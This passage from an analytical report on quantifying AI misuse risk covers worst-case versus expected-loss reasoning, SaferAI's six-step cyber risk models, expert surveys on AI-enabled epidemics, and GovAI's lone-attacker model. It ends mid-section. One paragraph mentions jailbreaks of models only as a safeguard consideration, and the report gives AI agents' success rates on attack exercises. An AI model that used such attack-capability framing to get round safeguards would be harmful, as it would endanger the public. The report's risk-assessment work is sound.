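SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that the mass attack had not come by 26 October. One research laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses. A researcher had also recorded 35 successful attacks, but on decoy servers that the researcher had deliberately made easy to attack. Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs warned that neither many attempts nor success against one server shows that an attack works on many kinds of server. He still wanted everyone to install the fix at once. Installing it takes so little effort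 that it makes sense even if an attack is unlikely.

Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, attributes the good outcome to the biggest web hosts receiving the fix privately before its public release, and to the flaws being hard to exploit. The private release is evidence that early patching helped, but it isn't evidence about the shutdowns. Whittaker also notes that much of the internet was still vulnerable on 30 October. Those sites are a rough control group for the ones that went offline, and no wave of attacks had hit them, so going offline probably prevented few break-ins in the first week. However, some attacks may have gone unreported, and Amazon found that a few attackers were using the flaws before the announcement.

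By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria". The absence of a disaster can't settle this, because it would follow either a successful precaution or an unnecessary one. The better question is whether the odds of disaster looked higher than the break-even probability on 21 October, when attackers had the details and most sites had only just received the fix. They probably did look higher for sites that would lose little by closing for a day.

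### Two nuclear studies

Nuclear safety researchers spent about 20 years moving from a worst case to an estimate with probabilities. In 1957, scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory completed a study known as WASH-740 for the US Atomic Energy Commission. They estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor near a city could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage. They also asked experts how likely a major accident was. The answers ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year, too wide a range to be much use.

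The worst case was still useful because electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors if a single accident could bankrupt them. Later that year, Congress limited the industry's total liability to $560 million per accident, most of which the government would pay. Like Gen Re's contract limit, this capped the amount owed without making an accident less harmful.

A team led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, supplied the missing probabilities in 1975 in the *Reactor Safety Study*, or WASH-1400. The team listed ways an accident could start, such as a broken pipe, and traced what would happen if each safety system then worked or failed. They estimated the chance of each failure from records of pumps, valves and human errors, and multiplied these chances along each path. They put the chance of a core meltdown at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and found that most meltdowns would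 kill few people or none.

| | WASH-740 (1957) | WASH-1400 (1975) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early deaths in the worst accident | 3,400 | 3,300 |
| Probability per reactor per year | No usable estimate | One in a billion |

The two studies modelled different reactors and accidents, so the match between their death tolls is partly a coincidence. But it shows that the worst case contributed little to the change in the argument. The summary of WASH-1400 compared the risk from 100 reactors to the risk from meteorites, a comparison nobody could have made with the 1957 figures.

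Critics objected that the new probabilities looked far more certain than they were. A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that the method was sound and a real advance, but that the study's margins of error were too narrow. The group could not tell whether the meltdown probability was too high or too low. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary, and two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down.

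One accident couldn't show that the estimate of one in 20,000 was wrong, but Three Mile Island did show the value of the study's list of accident paths. Rasmussen's team had warned that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed a great deal to the risk, and both played a part in the accident. Until then, regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks. People estimating AI risk could repeat the mistake in WASH-1400's summary by publishing a single probability without a range, but returning to the 1957 method would mean losing the list of accident paths.

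### Attackers who look for the weakest point

Unlike a reactor failure, an attack is aimed at a target someone chose. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox, 2011) argues that this undermines ordinary probability estimates. Attackers may know things the analyst doesn't, and they can respond to the analysis itself by avoiding the targets that defenders protect because of it. A defender might therefore prefer to use a worst-case figure.

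Suppose the warehouse has three doors, and a burglar has a 5% chance of getting through the first, 10% through the second and 45% through the third. A burglar who has inspected all three will pick the third, and AI makes inspection cheaper. GPT-5, for example, scanned smart contracts for $1.22 each. The owner should therefore use 45% rather than the 20% average. Once the third door is repaired, the owner should use 10%, the figure for the second door.

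This is a good reason to assume the burglar will choose the door that is worst for the owner, but it doesn't make success certain or establish how many burglars there are. With the $1 million average loss, the expected cost of an attempt rises from $200,000 to $450,000, still far below the $10 million exposure.

### Ruin

A second argument concerns losses that nobody can recover from. Taleb, Read and colleagues set it out in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). If the chance of ruin is p each year, the chance of ruin within n years is

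1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A 0.1% chance of ruin each year adds up to about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. A gambler who goes bankrupt can't win the money back, so an average over many gamblers is a poor guide for one who has to keep playing. Taleb and colleagues conclude that cost-benefit analysis is the wrong tool for such risks, and that people who want to take them should have to prove that what they plan to do is safe. They apply this only to harm that could spread through a whole system and be irreversible. They include genetically modified crops but not small-scale nuclear power, because the damage from a nuclear accident at that scale is local.

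Among AI risks, the argument fits an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of human control much better than theft from smart contracts. But it works only if the probability of ruin is high enough to matter over the period. If the annual chance of ruin is one in a billion, the chance over a thousand years is one in a million. The formula is therefore a reason to choose a long period and give full weight to everything that ruin would destroy, and an expected-loss estimate can do both.

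Schneier's objection applies here, since precautions have worst cases too. A ban on an AI system could delay a medicine or a defence against the same pandemic. Taleb and colleagues can answer that a delayed medicine isn't ruin, so the two worst cases aren't equal. That answer works when only one side of the decision could end in ruin, but if both could, someone has to compare the probabilities.

### Fat tails

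*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), by the economist Martin Weitzman, makes a more mathematical case about fat tails, distributions in which the probability of a loss falls slowly as the loss gets larger. The table shows two such distributions for a warehouse. In the first, a loss ten times as large is a tenth as likely, and in the second it is a fifth as likely.

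| Loss | Chance per year, first version | Contribution to expected loss | Chance per year, second version | Contribution to expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | 10% | $100 | 10% | $100 |
| $10,000 | 1% | $100 | 2% | $200 |
| $100,000 | 0.1% | $100 | 0.4% | $400 |
| $1 million | 0.01% | $100 | 0.08% | $800 |
| $10 million | 0.001% | $100 | 0.016% | $1,600 |
| Total | | $500 | | $3,100 |

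In the second version, the worst case accounts for about half of the expected loss even though it happens only once in 6,250 years. An owner with a century of records would probably have seen no loss above $100,000, and might estimate the expected loss at $700 a year when it is $3,100.

The warehouse holds only $10 million, so the table stops there. Without such a limit, the total in either version would grow forever. Weitzman argued that the economics of climate change has this problem because scientists can't learn enough from past data to rule out extreme warming, and people would pay almost anything to avoid losing almost everything. Under his assumptions the expected loss is infinite, and any finite answer depends mostly on where the analyst caps the damage.

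William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the result holds only in special cases, where the tail is fat enough and people treat the loss of their last bit of consumption as infinitely bad. But people accept small risks of death every day, for instance by driving.

Even if Nordhaus is right, Weitzman's argument is a serious warning for anyone estimating losses from cyber attacks or epidemics, where a few events cause most of the harm. It means that expected loss has to include the worst case, and that an estimate based on a short record without a disaster may be far too low.

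Very small probabilities cause a different problem. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an unarmed mugger who persuades his victim to hand over his wallet by promising a reward so vast that even a minute chance of it seems worth the money. Someone could justify any precaution in the same way by imagining a large enough harm. This is also an objection to expected loss, at least where people invent the probability. But when the size of the harm is known, multiplying it by the probability limits how much precaution is justified, whereas looking only at the worst case sets no limit. A one-in-a-trillion chance of killing eight billion people comes to 0.008 expected deaths, which wouldn't justify much unless future generations count too.

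### Harms that nobody can list in advance

All these arguments depend on the analyst knowing what could go wrong. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that with the most advanced AI systems, the analyst often doesn't. A regulator testing a new drug knows that it might damage the liver, and has to find out how often it does. But many of the harms AI could cause have never happened, and nobody has thought of them. The paper argues that probabilities lose much of their meaning when nobody can list the possible outcomes. People also tend to assume that the future will bring nothing worse than the past.

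But nobody can calculate a worst case for a harm they haven't thought of, either. Carpenter and colleagues don't recommend using one, and instead propose that one group write detailed scenarios of possible catastrophes and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each. The groups would work independently and repeat the process, so that harms gradually move from "unimagined" to "imagined but not yet observed". The US terrorism insurance programme provides a precedent, since it requires insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened.

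They expect the process to reduce both complacency and excessive pessimism, since a vivid but implausible story would receive a low probability. They support this with a mathematical model, so it remains to be seen how well underwriters can judge such stories. The proposal also can't remove harms that nobody has imagined, which is a good reason to keep some defences that don't depend on a particular scenario, such as emergency teams and stockpiles.

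### A test for choosing the figure

In most cases, a worst-case figure is enough if the decision would be the same were the loss a thousand times less likely. Gen Re's insurer could owe $8 billion however unlikely the loss is. But the warehouse guard would be an even worse bargain if the loss were less likely, so the owner needs to know the likelihood, or at least whether it is above 5%.

| Question to answer | Figure to use |
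| --- | --- |
| What is the most we could have to pay? | Worst-case exposure, for the party that pays |
| Is this risk small enough to ignore without further study? | Worst-case exposure, added up over the whole period |
| How large an emergency should we be able to handle? | Reasonable worst case, with a likelihood to set its priority |
| Is this precaution worth its cost when nobody trusts the odds? | Break-even probability |
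| How likely is a loss we couldn't survive? | Exceedance probability |
| Which of these risks deserves more money? | Expected loss, with exceedance probabilities if any loss could be ruinous |
| Has this AI system made things worse? | Marginal risk |

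## Building a likelihood-weighted estimate

Expected loss, marginal risk and exceedance probability are all calculated from probabilities, and for AI misuse someone usually has to estimate these. The most detailed published procedure for doing so comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit. Murray and colleagues set out its six steps, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies them to nine kinds of cyber attack. A simple example involving a warehouse is enough to show the arithmetic.

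### From a scenario to an estimate

The first step is to choose scenarios, because nobody can model every possible attack. Murray and colleagues list types of attacker, target and attack that combine to give 560 possibilities. They remove unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence sites, and favour those that have been common in the past or that AI would probably help with. Barrett and colleagues ended up with nine, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The nine don't add up to the total risk from cyber attacks, and they lean towards familiar kinds of attack. For the warehouse, one scenario is a local gang that breaks in at night to steal stock.

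The second step splits each scenario into factors that somebody can measure or estimate: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the harm per success. The probability of success usually needs splitting further. A burglar, for example, has to get through the door, avoid the alarm and carry the goods away. Narrow questions are easier to answer, and a separate figure for each step shows where a defence would help most. But each split may overlook some other way of succeeding, and experts may picture different things when they answer. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting once an expert can estimate the step. They also leave a step whole if there are good records of how often it succeeds but not of how it succeeds.

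The third step is to estimate the baseline. Suppose we estimate from police records that two gangs operate nearby, that each targets this warehouse about once in 40 years, and that one attempt in five succeeds. Barrett and colleagues relied on similar records of cyber attacks, mostly from before attackers used AI widely. More recent records already include attacks made with AI, so treating them as a no-AI baseline would probably understate the marginal risk.

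Experts then review the baseline. As a test, Murray and colleagues included three false probabilities among the 12 they sent to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it shows only that one reviewer noticed three wrong numbers.

The fourth step is to choose an indicator, a measurement that changes as AI improves. Barrett and colleagues used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, each with 40 hacking tasks. They wanted tests that the best models had not yet mastered, with tasks they could rank by difficulty. Neither benchmark measures skill at deceiving people, which some of the nine attacks depend on. Cybench has since become too easy. Anterola and colleagues report that the best models solved about 93% of it by July 2026. For a new lock opener, the indicator might be a set of 50 test locks ranked from easiest to hardest.

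In the fifth step, experts use the indicator to estimate the factors. For example, they estimate how likely a gang with the tool is to get through the warehouse door if lock 30 is the hardest that the tool can reliably open. Each expert gives a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again. Suppose they settle on 70% for the door, up from 50%, and expect the tool to attract one more gang.

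The sixth step combines everything.

| Factor | Without the tool | With the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gangs | 2 | 3 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Chance of getting through the door | 50% | 70% |
| Chance of then avoiding the alarm | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of then getting away with the goods | 50% | 50% |
| Average loss per burglary | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected loss per year | $10,000 | $21,000 |

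The tool raises the number of attempts by 50% and the chance of success by 40%, so the expected loss slightly more than doubles. The marginal risk is $11,000 a year.

The estimate should also reflect the experts' ranges. Suppose they think there could be between two and four gangs, and that the chance of opening the door is between 55% and 85%. Using both low values gives $11,000 a year and using both high values gives $34,000, but both factors are unlikely to be at the same extreme. Murray and colleagues therefore use a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each factor, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of results. Each run draws all its values from the same expert, so that the results reflect any expert's tendency to be pessimistic about every factor.

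### Most likely values and averages

Experts asked for a best guess tend to give the most likely value, but an expected loss needs the average. One common formula for converting between them, which Murray and colleagues use for quantities such as money, is

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

If a burglary could cost anything from $100,000 to $4.3 million and would most likely cost $400,000, the average is $1 million. An analyst who entered the best guess would understate the expected loss by 60%. (Murray and colleagues adjust the lowest and highest values to fit each expert's stated confidence, because people rarely give true limits.)

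Even this doesn't fully capture rare disasters. The experts' ranges describe how unsure they are about the average loss, not how much individual losses vary. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risk when a few huge losses dominate, and recommend modelling those separately.

### Results from the nine cyber models

Barrett and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. The nine estimated only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert had to provide 50 estimates, one for each combination of ten factors and five levels of AI ability, and then revise them. SaferAI put the cost at $10,000 and the time at eight weeks. For the other eight scenarios, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) produced estimates in the roles of five invented experts, and one human expert checked them for implausible values.

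In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected loss above the baseline. Amateur phishing had the largest increase. AI able to solve every task in both benchmarks raised the risk much further. No single factor explained the increases across all nine scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the main one. Skilled attackers didn't consistently gain more or less than unskilled ones.

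The two exceptions were espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, where the expected loss fell. The simulated experts thought AI might mislead or slow these attackers. But part of the fall may be an artefact, because the simulated experts tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. Suppose a simulated expert thinks burglars with the new tool would take between $200,000 and $800,000, and most likely $500,000. The most likely loss has risen from $400,000 to $500,000, but the average has fallen from $1 million to $500,000, only because the expert left out the largest burglaries.

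The ransomware scenario allows a comparison between simulated and human experts. Their probabilities were close, differing by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so the human estimates gave a much larger increase in total risk, in places more than ten times as large. If the human experts were right, the other eight scenarios may also understate the risk.

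The human answers also had problems. One expert gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. A few very high estimates pulled the average total above the middle half of the range. Barrett and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, which seems right, since the seven-in-nine result depends mostly on one language model's judgement.

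### Rules for combining steps

The right way to combine probabilities depends on how the steps fit together.

| Situation | Calculation | Example | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every step must succeed | Multiply the chances of success | Five steps at 50% each | 3% |
| Either route is enough, and the gang can try both | One minus the product of the chances of failure | Door 50%, roof 30% | 65% |
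| The gang can try only one route | Use the chance for the route it picks | It picks the door | 50% |
| The gang can repeat the whole attempt | One minus the chance that every attempt fails | Five independent attempts at 20% | 67% |

The multiplication rule works only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The repetition rule works only if the attempts are independent. For example, if the tool can't open this type of lock at all, five attempts are no more likely to succeed than one.

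If the owner restocks after each burglary, the expected loss is $1 million, because five attempts with a 20% chance of success each produce one burglary on average. Using the 67% chance of at least one burglary would give $670,000, which is too low because it leaves out the losses from any further burglaries.

Routes often share steps. Suppose a gang has a 65% chance of getting in through the door or the roof and, whichever way it gets in, a 40% chance of avoiding the alarm and carrying the goods away. Its overall chance is 65% × 40%, or 26%. Calculating each route separately (20% by the door and 12% by the roof) and then combining them gives 30%, which is too high because it allows the gang a second chance at the alarm.

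Analysts can also add a leak term, which is a small probability that an attack succeeds by a route nobody has thought of. Murray and colleagues left it out for simplicity. The omission matters little for a building with a weak door, but much more for a well-protected one. If the known routes have a 1% chance of success and there is a 2% chance that an unknown one works, the combined chance is about 3%. A leak term is therefore most important when an attack is estimated to be nearly impossible.

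Anterola and colleagues found a related problem in biology. Attackers could complete two of the stages in several ways, so giving each stage a single small probability would understate the chance of success.

### Steps that depend on each other

Treating linked steps as independent can produce a large error. Suppose half of the gangs are professionals who succeed at each step 90% of the time, and the rest are amateurs who succeed 10% of the time. The average chance of success at each step is 50%, so an analyst who multiplies that chance across five steps gets 3%. But professionals complete all five steps 59% of the time and amateurs almost never do, so the true average is about 30%.

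The analyst was wrong to use 50% for every step. Nine-tenths of the gangs that get through the door are professionals, so the chance of success at the second step is 82%, and it keeps rising after that. An analyst can either ask for the probability of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded, or make separate estimates for professionals and amateurs. Murray and colleagues do some of both, since each scenario specifies a type of attacker and the experts assume that the earlier steps succeeded.

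Steps can also be linked so that what helps with one hinders another. A gang that breaks down the door with a sledgehammer is more likely to get in but also more likely to be noticed.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each. After Trump won, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used the forecast to illustrate what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone can make almost anything seem improbable by listing enough stages and giving each a reasonable-looking probability.

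The reasoning behind the 2% estimate was weak because a candidate who has survived five stages is probably much stronger than he looked at the start, so 50% is too low for the sixth. The nomination itself doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, since unlikely things happen. People also hesitate to give probabilities close to 100%. An expert might not feel much difference between 90% and 99% on a single step, but over ten steps the combined chance is 35% at 90% each and 90% at 99% each.

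SaferAI's rules give some protection by excluding from its models steps that would help an attacker but aren't essential, and steps whose failure an earlier step already covers. The analyst can also compare the product of the step probabilities with the record of complete attacks. If the probabilities multiply to 3% but police records show that 20% of burglaries succeed, the analyst has probably split the attack too finely or ignored links between the steps.

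The opposite error is to drop real obstacles because the list has become long. Barrett and colleagues also save the experts' time by assuming that AI doesn't improve any step that already has at least an 85% chance of success. This can omit a relative increase of up to 18% in the chance of success for one such step, and up to 63% for three combined.

### Uplift counted twice and test scores taken literally

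An analyst can easily count the same help from AI twice. When the locksmiths raise their estimate of the chance of opening the door from 50% to 70%, they may already be allowing for better planning by the gang. A separate increase for planning would then count that improvement again. For some attacks, Barrett and colleagues handle this by setting the chance of completing the preparation to 100%. In the estimate, good preparation then raises the odds at later steps, and a complete failure to prepare lowers the number of attempts.

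Another shortcut is to use a test score as the probability that a real attack succeeds. Anterola and colleagues do this openly because they have nothing better. They use results from a cyber range, a simulated company network on which an AI agent tries to complete a 32-step exercise. Claude Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two, so Anterola and colleagues use success probabilities of about 60% and 20%.

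They also give several reasons for caution. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. The score depends on how much computing the tester uses, and it was still rising at the largest budget. Every run also started from the same entry point into the network, which a real attacker would have to find. For comparison, multiplying expert estimates for each step of a ransomware attack gives about 8%. The two attacks differ, and Anterola and colleagues treat the 8% as a placeholder, but choosing one source over the other would change the expected loss sevenfold.

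SaferAI uses test scores more cautiously, as evidence for experts to consider when estimating a probability. This adds the experts' errors, but it lets them consider how a real target differs from the test.

### Choosing a source for each probability

| Source | What it can show | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rates | How often people have attacked, and how often they succeeded | Few cases, and failed attempts often go unrecorded |
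| Controlled trials | How much AI helps people with a task | Slow and costly, and cover only part of an attack |
| Realistic test ranges | Whether AI can complete a long task by itself | Artificial targets and few runs |
| Expert elicitation | Informed opinion about things nobody has measured | Wide disagreement that is hard to resolve |
| Simulated experts | A language model's opinion, quickly and cheaply | Too little variety, and lower estimates than people give for quantities |

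Base rates are usually the best starting point for estimating the number of attempts. A recent trial is better for estimating how AI affects a person's work. Trials can go out of date quickly. Rodriguez and colleagues found mistakes in the advice of 2025 models that they no longer found in 2026 models. Expert opinion can fill the remaining gaps, but analysts should replace it with measurements whenever they can, because forecasters greatly overestimated how well novices with AI would do in the laboratory trial.

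The same trial shows how little one measurement may change the overall estimate. When Parry and colleagues showed their forecasters the result, 65 of the 77 responded. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Even among the forecasters who had best predicted the trial's result, the median estimate fell only from 0.18% to 0.10%.

### The Forecasting Research Institute survey

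The largest survey of experts on AI and biological risk, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, asked for an overall probability and skipped most of the steps leading to it. In it, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records estimated the chance that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then revised their estimates under 13 assumptions about what AI could do by early 2026.

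| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a known virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with two safeguards in place | 0.4% |

One safeguard was to keep the most advanced models private and protect them against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's restrictions. The other was to legally require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The median expert estimated that the two together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. That estimate assumes both safeguards are in place, and a single downloadable model with the same abilities would make the first ineffective.

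The 0.3% and 1.5% are exceedance probabilities. They don't distinguish an epidemic that kills 100,000 people from one that kills 50 million, so calculating expected deaths from them requires further assumptions.

At least one of the capabilities existed before the survey was published. The median respondent expected AI to match the top team of virologists only after 2030, but when the Forecasting Research Institute had a top team take the test, it found that AI already had. OpenAI's o3 reached that level by April 2025. The institute thought it likely that AI had also met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological risks. No published trial has shown close to half of non-experts making a virus.

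Read literally, this means the median expert's estimate for 2028 should now be 1.5%. But when Parry and colleagues surveyed a different group later in 2025, after o3 had passed the test, the median was again 0.3%. The later question was slightly broader, since it also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, so the median should have been higher, if anything. Perhaps few of the forecasters knew about the test result. Or perhaps passing the test seemed less alarming once it had happened, because experts had imagined that an AI system able to pass it would also be much better at helping people in a laboratory.

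The two surveys agree more closely about practical skill. Parry and colleagues' forecasters gave a 1.3% chance of an outbreak if half the novices in a future trial could complete the core tasks with AI, close to the 1.25% in the earlier survey. People who estimate biological risk should probably give more weight to what novices can do in a laboratory than to how AI scores on tests.

### Whether to ask for the total directly

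Splitting an attack into steps may be worse than asking experts how much damage to expect in total. In an online discussion of SaferAI's method, one critic argued that experts who estimate the total can allow for things the models leave out. For example, if an attack becomes very profitable, many more people will try it, and defenders who lose a lot of money will improve their security. The critic also thought that agreement on narrow questions could be misleading. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, which SaferAI has already decided for them.

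A SaferAI researcher replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and cited older studies in which splitting a question improved estimates. People who answer a broad question may also be imagining quite different attacks, which makes their disagreement hard to interpret. A single total also can't show which step to defend. But the researcher conceded that SaferAI had not compared the two approaches, and that combining the answers could cancel the gains from asking narrow questions.

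Both methods have merit, and an assessor can use them together. If the step-by-step calculation gives the warehouse an expected loss of $21,000 a year and experienced detectives estimate $100,000, the gap is a reason to look for a missing route, a link between steps or a scenario that one estimate leaves out. The detectives should give their total before they see the calculation, so that it doesn't influence them.

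### Attackers and defenders who respond

Multiplying average values assumes that the factors don't affect each other. Louis Anthony Cox's *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008) criticised a terrorism risk formula for making this assumption. The formula multiplies the chance of an attack (threat), the chance that it succeeds (vulnerability) and the harm (consequence). Terrorists prefer targets that are both weak and valuable, so the three tend to rise and fall together.

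Suppose the warehouse owner thinks a new tool has an even chance of working. If it works, gangs will make 0.15 attempts a year, each with a 40% chance of success. If it doesn't, they will make 0.05 attempts a year, each with a 20% chance. Multiplying the averages, 0.1 attempts and 30%, gives an expected loss of $30,000 a year. Calculating the two cases separately gives $60,000 and $10,000, which average $35,000. The difference is modest here, but it grows when attackers respond strongly to a better chance of success. SaferAI's models have this weakness, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge.

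Cox also objected to adding up the risks of separate targets. If the owner fits a stronger door, the gangs may rob a neighbouring warehouse instead. The owner's expected loss falls, but the city's may hardly change.

In 2008, the US National Research Council made a similar criticism of an official assessment of bioterrorism risk. The assessment gave fixed probabilities to terrorists' decisions, as an engineer might to a valve failure. The council's committee recommended models in which terrorists watch what defenders do and adapt.

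Such models need assumptions about what attackers want and know, which may be no easier to estimate than the probabilities they replace. A simpler approach is to calculate the risk before and after people respond to it, as Anterola and colleagues do for defenders. Their illustrative estimate of the extra harm from AI-assisted cybercrime is $67.9 billion a year if defenders gain nothing from AI. If defensive AI prevents three-quarters of the harm from common crimes such as phishing, the estimate falls to $30.7 billion. Both totals are very rough, since they depend on a figure for the harm from all cybercrime that could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. But the defenders' response could still halve the estimate, and SaferAI's nine models assume defenders don't respond.

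### Probabilities too unreliable for policy

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most sweeping objection. They argue that a forecast can rest on a record of similar events, a well-tested theory or somebody's judgement, and that human extinction by AI leaves only judgement. Forecasters with good track records don't solve the problem, because they earned those records on more ordinary events, and nobody can score forecasts of very rare ones.

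Their objection is about extinction, and it is much weaker for cybercrime. Thefts are frequent and many victims report them, so a bad model's predictions will eventually be visibly wrong. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts ten times as much damage once criminals have a particular AI. If losses then stay flat, the model needs revising. SaferAI has not yet tested its models in this way. One of them predicts that ransomware attacks per criminal group will rise substantially once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and security companies should be able to detect such a rise.

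The objection is stronger for biological attacks, where the historical record isn't enough to tell whether the annual risk is 0.3% or 1.5%. The experts thought that two safeguards would remove most of the added risk. Though only an opinion, this might still help a government choose between safeguards, since the comparison doesn't depend on either number being exactly right. Anterola and colleagues used SaferAI's method to look for a harm-based safety threshold for both biological and cyber attacks, but produced a dollar estimate only for cyber attacks. They judged that there was too little evidence to support a number for biology, partly because there are no agreed tests of how much AI helps with some of the later stages. Instead, they listed the missing measurements.

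## Two published estimates worked through

Few researchers have traced an AI misuse risk from a capability test to an estimate of annual loss. Two of the most detailed public attempts come from GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy. Luca Righetti's 2025 report estimates deaths from epidemics that lone attackers might start. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, estimate the economic damage from malicious programs that spread themselves between computers and destroy data. Both reports give an alarming figure and a much smaller one, with enough of the inputs for a reader to check most of the steps between them.

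### Six factors for a lone attacker

Righetti considers only individuals and very small groups who try to start an epidemic. He leaves out states, larger organisations and weapons that don't spread from person to person, so his total isn't the whole biological risk. His model multiplies six factors:

expected deaths per year = people × technical success × practical success × willingness × chance of take-off × deaths after take-off

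Practical success is the chance that someone who could succeed under ideal conditions also succeeds in the real world, where they might get caught or fail in some other way. Willingness is the share of capable people who try in a given year. An attack "takes off" if it kills at least 10,000 people. Skill and willingness vary with training, so Righetti estimates the first four factors separately for three groups.

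| Factor | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Technical success | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Practical success | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million capable people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Chance of take-off | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Average deaths after take-off | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

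The evidence is much better for some of these figures than for others. The head counts come mostly from education and income statistics, and the death figures come from records of natural epidemics. For technical success, Righetti had to rely on surveys and analogies because nobody had yet published a study of how non-experts perform.

The chance of take-off is the product of three judgements (40%, 50% and 80%). This comes to 16%, which he reports as about 20%. He drew heavily on private conversations with experts and left out details that might help an attacker. Leaving them out seems right, but it means outsiders can't properly check the figure. When he surveyed experts and forecasters on a closely related question, their answers split into two camps, so he gave the survey little weight.

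Willingness is the most uncertain factor. Past terrorism suggests about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year. Publicly known attempts to assassinate US presidents, which Righetti uses as a rough analogy, suggest about 0.1 per million people. Some survey answers were as high as 100 per million, but he suspects those respondents misread the question. He settled on 0.3 per million for PhDs and 0.03 per million for science graduates, and in both cases the top of his range is 100 times the bottom.

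### What changes when AI crosses the thresholds

Righetti then supposes that AI crosses two thresholds. In one trial, AI raises the share of science graduates who succeed technically from 1% to 11%. In another, a panel of judges rates the plans graduates make with AI as satisfactory.

To match, he raises technical success to 11% for science graduates, 40% for PhDs and 1% for everyone else. He also doubles the willingness of the two less trained groups, since more people may try something that looks likely to work. He leaves practical success unchanged, even though one of the thresholds concerns planning. He assumes that the lower average ability of the newly capable people roughly cancels the benefit of better plans.

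| | Baseline (90% range) | AI crosses both thresholds (90% range) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People able to carry out an attack | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02%–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15%–13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

The number of capable people grows elevenfold but the chance of an epidemic only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less willing. Multiplying his central values suggests that PhDs account for roughly three-quarters of the risk at baseline but about a fifth after AI crosses the thresholds, when science graduates account for about 60%.

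In a harsher scenario, technology also makes the outbreak worse. Righetti raises the chance of take-off to 30% and the average deaths to 10 million. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only a little further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths reach 52,000 a year, with a 90% range of 4,000 to 985,000.

### A row with the wrong label

The summary table in GovAI's report has one row labelled backwards. The row gives the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped" as 67% for PhDs and 33% for the other groups, which would mean that PhDs fail twice as often as novices. In the detailed section on this factor, Righetti lists 65% and 26% as the chances of success, and explains that he expects PhDs to cope better with practical obstacles.

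Even with the label corrected, the first three factors in the summary table multiply to about 152,000 capable people, not the printed 89,000. The values in the detailed sections give about 98,000, which is much closer. Most of the difference between the two results comes from the technical success rate for "everyone else", which is 0.1% in the summary and 0.05% in the detailed section. The detailed sections are the better source of inputs for anyone reusing the model, although their text mentions a 50% practical success rate for a group whose table entry is 26%.

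### Why 2.5 million × 0.15% doesn't give 2,000

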